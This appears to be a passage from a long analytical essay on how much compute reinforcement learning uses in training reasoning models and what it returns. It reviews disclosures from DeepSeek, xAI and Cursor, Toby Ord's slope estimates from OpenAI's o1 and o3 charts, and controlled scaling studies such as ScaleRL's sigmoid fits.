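Both models had good benchmark scores. Before RL, however, Nvidia had trained its model to imitate worked reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had done the same with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done the RL that produced those examples. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL compute a model received, and the two models are a poor guide to o1 and o3, which had no stronger reasoning model to copy.

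### What a tenfold increase costs

Suppose pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 0.01, for a total of 1.01. Increasing RL compute tenfold raises the total to 1.10, an increase of 9%.

The next tenfold increase takes RL from 0.1 units to 1 and the total from 1.1 to 2, which is 82% more. RL and pre-training are now equal. A third takes RL to 10 units and the total to 11, so the developer needs 5.5 times as much compute as before. In general, if RL starts at a fraction *r* of pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by

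(1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*)

DeepSeek could have run ten times as much RL on R1-Zero with about a third more total chip-hours, including pre-training. Another tenfold increase in RL would have multiplied that new total by about 3.5.

This is why RL compute could grow much faster than training budgets in 2025, and why Josh You expected the growth to slow abruptly. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training needs about 15 months to increase RL compute another tenfold, even if its pre-training compute stays flat.

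### Grok 4

In July 2025, xAI described Grok 4's RL as being "at pretraining scale", the first claim that RL compute had matched pre-training compute. The Information reported that xAI's tenfold increase in RL compute was relative to Grok 3. Khatri and colleagues describe the same increase, but they cite xAI, so this is not an independent estimate. If the two models used similar amounts of pre-training compute, RL compute rose from about a tenth of that amount to roughly the same amount, and total compute less than doubled.

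"Pretraining scale" could mean the same FLOP, the same chip-hours, or the same cluster as pretraining. Equal chip-hours seems the most natural reading, since the company was describing how it used 200,000 chips. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, RL would then have used 14% to 44% as many FLOP as pretraining.

xAI also reported that engineering work had made its training six times as compute-efficient. It did not specify whether the tenfold increase already included this. If it did, the run used less than twice as much raw computing power as the one before. If it didn't, the effective increase was more like sixtyfold.

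### Disclosures from December 2025 onwards

DeepSeek's RL compute grew much more slowly than xAI's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published that December, puts post-training compute at more than 10% of pre-training compute, a figure that includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. If DeepSeek measured it against the original 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times what R1 had taken 11 months earlier. At You's rate of a tenfold increase every three to five months, it would have grown at least 150-fold.

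DeepSeek named insufficient post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models were falling further behind closed ones on complex tasks. This fits Amodei's secondary forecast that fewer companies would be able to keep up once RL became expensive, although DeepSeek also reported that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.

RL compute is harder to measure for DeepSeek's next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. V3.2 had then gone through a further round of RL on all kinds of task together, but for V4 DeepSeek replaced this round with on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own attempts, as in RL, but learns by matching the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to each token, not from a reward for correct answers. Whether this stage counts towards RL compute depends on how RL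 is defined. Pre-training compute also grew. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the figure for V3. RL compute would therefore have had to triple to stay in the same proportion to pre-training compute.

The highest RL shares of training compute come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that the model was trained with 20 times as much RL as Composer 1, on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, then RL for Composer 1 had used at least 5% as much compute as pre-training, and the twentyfold increase roughly doubled total training compute.

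Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to "additional training and RL" and the rest to its base model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The 85% includes further pre-training on code, and Cursor has not said how much was RL. Because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, Cursor didn't have to pay for the original pre-training and could put nearly its whole budget into RL. A high RL share therefore doesn't mean that Cursor used more RL compute than OpenAI or xAI.

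Other companies published less. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's August announcement that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for its new model, but the quoted phrase doesn't specify the size of the increase. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that laboratories were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". This supports the direction of their forecast from the previous June but gives no amount.

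| Model | RL compute | Relative to pre-training | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 times o1 | Unknown | No share published |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800 hours | 3.8% | Chip-hours, RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 H800 hours | 5.5% | Chip-hours, including data preparation |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100 hours | Under 1% | Estimated FLOP, RL only |
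| Phi-4-reasoning | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated FLOP, RL only |
| Grok 4 | About 10 times Grok 3 | "Pretraining scale" | Unit not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not given separately | Over 10% | Cost of all post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1 | Over 100% | Compute for all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | Not given separately | About 570% | All training after Kimi K2.5, including more pre-training |

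### Research compute

These figures describe the final training run that produced a released model. Before that run, a company tests training methods, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The MiniMax estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

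The final runs in these estimates include pre-training, and nobody has published how the remaining spending divides between pre-training and RL, so multiplying R1's $294,000 by ten would not give a valid estimate of DeepSeek's RL research budget. But there is good evidence that RL experiments came to need a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours for a single study of RL methods, nearly three times as many as R1 had needed and on newer chips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, reports that by 2026 a single experimental run could take 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, the upper end being as many as R1-Zero's entire training took.

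Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only 9% to the final run, but a developer may have to test many recipes at close to the new scale before it trusts one of them. With those tests included, the early increases probably took well over 9% more compute.

### Amodei's forecast: probably right about hundreds of millions

Amodei's starting point holds up well: DeepSeek later put R1's cost between the $100,000 and the $1 million that he had mentioned.

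xAI probably passed the $100 million threshold within six months of the forecast. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, a cluster of 200,000 chips costs between $7 million and $14 million a day, so a run that used all of it would reach $100 million in one to two weeks. xAI has not published the length of the run, but DeepSeek's pre-training took almost two months, and a run "at pretraining scale" would be surprisingly short if it ended within a fortnight.

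The alternative threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to reach than the dollar threshold because Epoch AI converted dollars to FLOP at pre-training efficiency. If RL utilization is 5–20%, the same cluster would need one to four months to reach it. It is unclear whether Grok 4 did. The dollar figure is the fairer test because Amodei was writing about money.

If all spending on RL counts, he was almost certainly right, and OpenAI may already have passed the $100 million threshold when he wrote. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs in 2024, the year it developed o1, and $100 million would be just over 2% of that. None of the disclosures shows a single RL run costing billions, so that part of the forecast remains unconfirmed.

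### Epoch AI's forecast: right in chip-hours, uncertain in FLOP

Whether You was right to expect parity by about May 2026 depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. xAI probably reached parity in chip-hours in July 2025, two months after the forecast. In FLOP, Grok 4 was probably still short by a factor of two to seven, and no leading developer has published a figure that would show whether it closed the gap by May 2026. Composer 1.5 did pass its base model's compute by then, but Cursor was working at a much smaller scale than the largest training runs.

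The forecast was about right even though one of its inputs was far too high. You's illustration started from R1, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, when the largest training runs used a little over 10²⁶. Closing that gap required just over two tenfold increases, which would take 7 to 11 months at the assumed pace. R1-Zero's actual total was nearer 10²² FLOP, so the gap was about four tenfold increases, which would have taken 12 to 20 months. However, You's forecast allowed for o1 and o3 having used more RL compute than R1, and the speed with which xAI reached pre-training scale suggests that the leading American companies were further along than DeepSeek.

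The evidence for the second half of the forecast, a sharp slowdown after parity, is weaker. xAI has not reported another tenfold increase since Grok 4. Cursor's plans fit the pattern better. After putting most of its compute into training on top of other companies' models, it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so its compute budget must again cover pre-training. The new model will use ten times as much total compute, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

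## What OpenAI's charts imply about the return on RL compute

Ord's forecast that RL gains requiring little compute were nearly over depends on an estimate of how much performance improves with each increase in RL compute. He had no internal data, so he measured slopes on OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts and combined them with published estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for pre-training compute.

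### How Ord arrived at 10,000

Ord reads the o1 charts as showing that scores rose from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, and from 33% to 66% with the same increase in RL compute. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase for inference and 16.5 for RL, a ratio he rounds to two to one.

On a logarithmic axis, halving the slope squares the compute needed. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes two increases, or 100 times the compute. At 15 points it takes four, or 10,000 times. If the inference slope is *s* times the RL slope, then

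RL multiple = (inference multiple)ˢ

With *s* = 2, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL compute, and a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens.

Ord calculated a second slope from the training chart in the o3 livestream, which used another version of the AIME. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. This is close to the first slope, so returns had not visibly shrunk by the time OpenAI trained o3. But the two charts aren't fully independent, because both include o1.

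Ord also compared finished models and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as his rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL compute. o3 in turn needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The second comparison can't test the rule, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute and Ord used the rule to guess it. In both comparisons, some of the improvement may also have come from a better base model or better training methods, in which case the extra RL compute was worth less than a threefold increase in tokens.

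### Recomputing the figure

The 10,000 depends partly on rounding and partly on the assumption that accuracy rises in a straight line. An alternative is to assume that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line. For an accuracy of *p*, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has +1.39 and 20% has −1.39. The same step in log-odds changes accuracy by fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%, so the curve flattens towards both ends.

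Both readings are reasonable over a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models RL as shifting a model's preferences among problem-solving strategies. It derives both a straight line and an S-shaped curve as local approximations to RL's progress.

On the log-odds reading, going from 20% to 80% is a rise of 2.77. The o1 training chart shows a rise of 1.37 over two tenfold increases in compute, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take about 4.04 tenfold increases. The table gives the result for each chart and reading.

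| Training chart | Reading | Gain per tenfold increase in RL compute | RL multiple needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Straight line | 16.5 points | About 4,300 |
| o1 | Log-odds | 0.69 | About 11,000 |
| o3 | Straight line | 15.5 points | About 7,400 |
| o3 | Log-odds | 0.76 | About 4,500 |

Ord's 10,000 is near the top of this range, but the true ratio of slopes is still close to two, between 1.8 and 2.0. Compared with the other reading, the log-odds reading makes RL look worse on the o1 chart and better on the o3 chart.

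The range of 4,000 to 11,000 covers only the shape of the curve and the choice of training chart, and assumes that Ord read the charts correctly. If he misread each end of the o1 training chart by three percentage points in opposite directions, the straight-line figure could be as low as about 1,200 or as high as about 28,000. He also reads the top of the inference chart as roughly 80%, but OpenAI reported a single-attempt score of 74% for o1 on the 2024 AIME at its highest inference setting, and did not explain the difference. If the chart ends at 74%, matching the 100-fold increase in inference would take about 1,900 times as much RL compute.

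Ord could, however, have overestimated the return on RL compute. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports a tenfold increase in both training and inference compute for o3. If the later points on the training charts reflect longer answers, RL compute improved performance less than Ord calculated.

Ord's rule uses only multiples of compute, so it can be applied to the charts' slopes without the absolute amounts, which are hidden on the axes. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* argued that these amounts probably differ greatly between the two charts, since a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training but not on a single answer.

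All the training slopes also come from one company and one kind of mathematics contest. As far as Ord knew, OpenAI had not published RL training curves for other benchmarks.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord asked how much more RL compute would produce a gain as large as the one from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's reasoning, RL compute would have to grow by the square of that factor, or roughly a million times, to produce the same gain.

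A 100-fold increase in pre-training compute gives the same gain as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, and matching each tenfold increase in inference takes a 100-fold increase in RL compute. Matching a tenfold increase in pre-training therefore takes 1,000 times as much RL compute, and matching a 100-fold increase takes a million times as much.

The unrounded slopes give a multiple between about 280,000 and 1.2 million, which is close enough to a million for Ord's purpose. The exchange rate between pre-training and inference is less well supported. Jones's estimate predates o1 by three years, and Ord combines it with slopes from a single mathematics exam to describe a gain in general ability. If 100 times more inference were enough to match 100 times more pre-training, Ord's multiple would fall from a million to 10,000. Ord calls the estimate an educated guess.

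In October 2025, Ord thought developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his rule, that growth was worth about one GPT generation. He calculated that another millionfold increase, starting from Grok 4, would use five years of the world's electricity.

### How much of the gain came from longer thinking

Ord also doubted the return on RL compute because, he argued, most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from letting them think for longer.

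Ord started from data behind Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates that an ordinary model would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training compute to match an early reasoning model. He wanted to know how much of that advantage remained when both models generated the same amount of text.

He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's accuracy at several answer lengths and drew a line through the points. The older model's score was slightly below the line. He took the vertical gap as the gain from RL at equal length and attributed the rest of the improvement along the line to extra tokens.

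| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Epoch AI's researchers had credited RL with about half of the gain by comparing the older model with the reasoning model when its thinking mode was off. Even then, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the older model, so part of that half came from longer answers.

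Ord's split is useful for separating gains that take extra compute only once, in training, from gains that take extra compute at every use, but it is less useful for explaining what caused the gains. RL trained the model to use a chain of thought 30 times as long, and the older model would probably have gained much less from the same number of tokens. Crediting the whole 45 points on Mock AIME to inference therefore understates RL's contribution.

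The comparison also covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, so it can't show what happens when a developer increases RL compute another tenfold. Ord noted that outsiders could not easily check this, because successive public models differ in many ways besides RL.

### One bit per attempt

Ord attributes the poor returns to how little feedback a model gets for the computing power RL uses. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quantifies a complaint much like Karpathy's about the straw.

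Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely outcomes. In pre-training, the model receives the actual next token after each prediction. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, but the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the training.

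In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information from a whole attempt, and it gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. Attempts in the o1 period ran to 10,000 tokens or more, so the model got at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For software tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt needs about a million tokens, which would make the gap about 100 times larger.

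In the earlier example, 4 of 16 attempts at one problem were right. At that 25% success rate, each result carries about 0.81 bits, so all 16 carry about 13 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 160,000 tokens to get those 13 bits. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would provide about 480,000 bits.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warned against reading too much into them. Many of the bits in pre-training are close to worthless, such as the exact wording of a careless comment on a web page, whereas the success or failure of an attempt in RL is nearly always relevant. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more information than pass or fail. Ord's best guess was that the lack of information limits breadth more than depth, so RL can make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on but teaches it less about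 everything else.

One commenter on Ord's later essay objected that its argument doesn't explain the slopes. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to deliver the same information, the whole curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis, but its slope wouldn't change. For the slope to be shallower, RL's efficiency must fall faster than pre-training's as training goes on.

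Ord agreed that the explanation didn't quite fit, and suggested that growing attempt length could supply the missing part. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 500 tokens per attempt early in training and about 9,000 after some 8,000 steps, with a roughly linear increase in between. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps *n*, so does the cost of each step, and total compute grows as *n*². A hundred times more compute then buys only ten times more steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps,

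log(steps) = ½ × log(compute) + a constant

so the slope against compute is half what it would have been with attempts of constant length.

This accounts for a factor of two, but Ord's millionfold estimate requires RL's slope to be a third of pre-training's. The commenter thought the effect was real but smaller than Ord claimed, and guessed that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute was worth 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases in RL compute, not 3. On that guess, a gain of one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

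If longer attempts are part of the problem, developers can reduce it by limiting their length. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty on thinking time. On the AIME and some other tests, the model at first improved by thinking for longer. Under the penalty, it then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, before its answers grew longer again and its scores rose further. More RL therefore doesn't have to mean longer answers. But Meta plots its gains against training steps rather than compute, so its charts can't show whether the penalty improved the slope Ord measured.

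### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL compute for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. It also agrees that when RL lets a model do new and harder tasks, it does so largely by making longer outputs useful.

In its reply, Epoch AI is more sceptical about the 10,000 figure. Ord had read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Epoch AI's main objection is that a better algorithm can change the slope. It cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues, whose training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1.

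If the slope were 33 points per tenfold increase in RL compute instead of 16.5, going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times more RL compute rather than 4,300, because the slope determines the exponent. RL compute would then be slightly more productive than inference compute on the o1 charts.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its slope has improved that much. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than o1 or o3 probably did, and they compared two published recipes, neither of which is known to be OpenAI's. OpenAI may have had a better method than GRPO from the start. Later improvement is plausible because, as Epoch AI argues, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. Epoch AI adds that much of the work since o3 has gone into extending RL beyond mathematics and coding, and an AIME curve would not show gains from that work.

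The reply also disputes how long the extra inference costs will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at a high reasoning setting used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million to reach a similar score. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold. Over eight months, that equals a fivefold fall per year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times.

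A newer model matched an older one with far fewer reasoning tokens, which counts against a strong version of the prediction in Ord's paper that most future gains from RL would require orders of magnitude more of them. But the comparison doesn't show that RL compute was the reason. GPT-5.2 may be a larger model, and better pre-training can also shorten the reasoning a problem needs. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which lowers costs without any increase in RL.

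Epoch AI warns that these imitations tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so prices based on benchmark scores may overstate how much the price of a given ability has fallen. The best current results may still be expensive even as the price of matching last year's falls.

### The cost of a task compared with a person's pay

Whether longer reasoning is a burden depends on what it replaces. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from extra inference, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it could replace. He partly withdrew the argument that July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), because of an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff for Redwood Research.

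Woodruff used METR's records of models attempting tasks of known length. For each model, Woodruff took successful attempts at tasks close to the model's time horizon, estimated their cost from token counts and public prices, and divided that by the cost of having a person do the same tasks. The ratio was about 3%, with no upward trend in newer models. Newer models wrote far more tokens mainly because they did longer tasks, which also take people longer.

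Woodruff then asked how fast time horizons would have grown if a model had to succeed within a fixed budget. Time horizons doubled about every three months from 2024 onwards with no limit on cost, and almost as fast with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost.

Ord had earlier found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best models was rising exponentially. He calculated hourly cost by dividing the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. Woodruff objects that this budget has to cover the longest tasks the model solves, which can be several times longer than the horizon. For example, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

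Counting only successes favours Woodruff's conclusion, because a model may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Including failures raised the figures for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts cost a lot, but there was still no upward trend. The tasks are mostly well-specified software work, and Woodruff had to assume how the tokens divided between input and output. Wiblin rightly notes that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

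It is still good evidence that inference costs had not become a barrier by 2026. If a model costs 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think for about 30 times as long and pay no more than it would for the person. By Ord's rule, getting the same improvement from training would take roughly 900 times as much RL compute. Wiblin cautions that extra thinking on this scale doesn't always help much and would bring only a one-off gain.

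### What survives of the estimate

Ord's slopes fairly describe OpenAI's early reasoning models on the AIME. His figure of 10,000 reasonably summarizes OpenAI's charts, as long as it is read as somewhere in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

This figure is a poor guide to later models, because a better training recipe could reduce it to less than 100. The figure of a million is even weaker, because doubling RL's slope would cut it to 1,000, the lower end of the commenter's guess.

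If a developer already uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training, even a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute would require about 500 times as much total training compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in 2025, that would take about four and a half years. A 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would take about six years, and a millionfold increase about nine and a half.

Ord's conclusion is therefore more robust than his number. If xAI reached parity in mid-2025, adding RL compute without changing the recipe would probably not produce a gain the size of a GPT generation before about 2030, even on the most favourable of these figures.

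## What controlled experiments found about scaling RL

Ord had to estimate the return on RL compute from charts with no compute figures on their axes. Researchers with their own chips can measure it directly by keeping the base model, training problems and recipe fixed and recording the score as training uses more compute. The largest published study of this kind appeared in October 2025, the same month as Ord's forecast.

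### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe an RL run with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

score(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

The score is the average share of problems that the model solves in one attempt, and C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R₀ is the starting score and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the most the run can gain. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B measures efficiency, and a higher B means the score climbs more steeply around the midpoint.

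Suppose a model starts at 20% and has an asymptote of 60%, with a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain | Score | Points gained from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 23.6% | – |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40.0% | 16.4 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 56.4% | 16.4 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 59.6% | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 60.0% | 0.4 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours costs 9,000 hours and brings 16.4 points. The next tenfold increase costs 90,000 hours and brings 3.2.

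Around its midpoint, the curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Someone who saw only that stretch could reasonably fit a log-linear law, like the straight line through OpenAI's o1 charts. In the example, the score rises from 29.6% at 316 hours to 50.4% at 3,160, so the line gains 20.8 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At 6,320 hours, the line predicts 56.6% and the sigmoid 54.5%, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. At 31,600 hours, the line predicts 71% and the sigmoid 59%.

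### Predicting the second half of a run

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The researchers first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They checked the recipe by undoing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

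The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but on newer chips. The researchers fitted the sigmoid to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early scores are erratic. The fitted curve, with an asymptote of 64.5%, closely predicted scores over the remaining 50,000.

This was an easier test than it sounds. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 hours and B was 1.70, so the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if it had started from a score of zero, it would have improved by only about three percentage points between 50,000 and 100,000 hours.

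The sigmoid did better than a power law, the curve researchers usually use to describe pre-training. In a power law, the distance to the asymptote shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Fitting one to the same data gave an asymptote of 100%, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's asymptote fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

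However, nobody can observe an asymptote directly. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same sigmoid to a model learning to prove theorems. Its estimate of the asymptote varied by only 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. They still treat the fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute.

Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They fitted a curve to its scores over the first 16,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores up to 45,000. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute, and its fitted curve leveled off at 71%. If both models' fits are right, no amount of RL on the smaller model would have matched Scout. The comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train each model.

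| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Asymptote | GPU-hours to reach 95% of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | About 12,000 |
| Same model, longer attempts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | About 54,000 |
| Same model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | About 62,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | About 25,000 |

The last column follows from the fitted values. On all four curves, going from 5% to 95% of a model's possible gain takes about 20 to 35 times as much compute. The curve in OpenAI's o3 chart rises over a 10,000-fold range of compute. OpenAI may have trained on problems with a much wider spread of difficulty, or changed the model and the problems along the way. If it did change them, the chart shows a series of improving recipes and is weak evidence of how long one run can keep improving.

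### What raised the ceiling and what only saved compute

One of the changes that raised the asymptote most was to the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into changes in the weights. With GRPO and its variant DAPO, the model can stop learning from a token once the token's probability has moved too far since the model wrote the attempt. CISPO, a loss function from MiniMax, limits the influence of such a token but still lets the model learn from it. CISPO had a much higher asymptote than DAPO's loss function in the early comparisons.

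The other was numerical precision. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the weights run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm compares those probabilities, so small discrepancies can distort training. Using more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the asymptote from 52% to 61%.

Longer attempts and larger batches also raised the asymptote, but they slowed early progress. On the fitted curves, the standard run had made about 70% of its possible gain by 4,000 hours, while the run with longer attempts had made 12%. A developer choosing between them after a short trial could easily have picked the standard run, despite its lower asymptote.

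Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. They included how to average the loss over tokens and attempts, how to scale advantages, and whether to penalize long answers. Updating the weights on the chips that generated attempts, without waiting for those attempts to finish, also saved compute because fewer chips sat idle.

Which of the two kinds a change belongs to depends on the rest of the recipe. The 8-billion-weight model's asymptote hardly moved when Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, or when they separately went back to DAPO's loss function. Most of the nine-point gain from better precision therefore came from repairing a weakness that other parts of ScaleRL also reduced. The fix did still help Scout with the full recipe. The asymptotes from three repeats of the same ScaleRL run differed from their average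 by up to 1.5 points, so the researchers treat differences of less than two points as noise.

The sigmoid also can't predict that a run will become unstable. The study's baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once more than 10% of attempts ran past the length limit. The version of GRPO modelled on DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the stable part of either run would have predicted a ceiling far above what the model reached.

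### Larger models and more attempts

A month earlier, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had reported on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained the models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the error rate, the share of test problems a model got wrong. It followed a power law:

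log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error rate by the same proportion. If k were 0.1, the cut would be about a fifth. Larger models had a higher k, but k rose more slowly with size beyond 32 billion weights. A fit to the models with up to 32 billion weights accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-weight model would learn. With little compute, the 32-billion-weight model did better than the largest one because it could complete more training steps with the same amount of compute.

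The same law fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, though they scored lower than the Qwen models. The largest Llama model scored about 50% on the test problems, and the largest Qwen model about 59%.

This law has no ceiling below 100%, which seems to contradict the sigmoid. The most likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues mostly measured the steep part of the curve, and they say the steady trend occurs during a period of rapid improvement. Their law is useful for comparing models during that period, but it doesn't show that errors would keep falling at the same rate in a much longer run.

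The study's results reduce the worry that a shortage of training problems will limit scaling. With the total amount of training held constant, reusing the same problems up to 25 times did little harm, although reusing them 100 times led to overfitting. The results give more support to the worry that skills might not carry over to other subjects. Training on mathematics improved scores on unseen mathematics tests, but it barely helped with programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

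A developer also has to decide how to divide RL compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to study this. They measured compute by the total number of attempts:

total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

With a small budget, few attempts at each problem and many training steps worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and the researchers found no further improvement when they tried up to 2,048. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem for R1-Zero.

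On easy problems, the extra attempts helped mostly by making the model more consistent, so that it got four out of four attempts right more often. On hard problems, they helped by producing rare successes, without which GRPO has nothing to learn from. However, the best number of attempts was lower on hard problems, because a developer could use a lot of compute on problems the model never solved.

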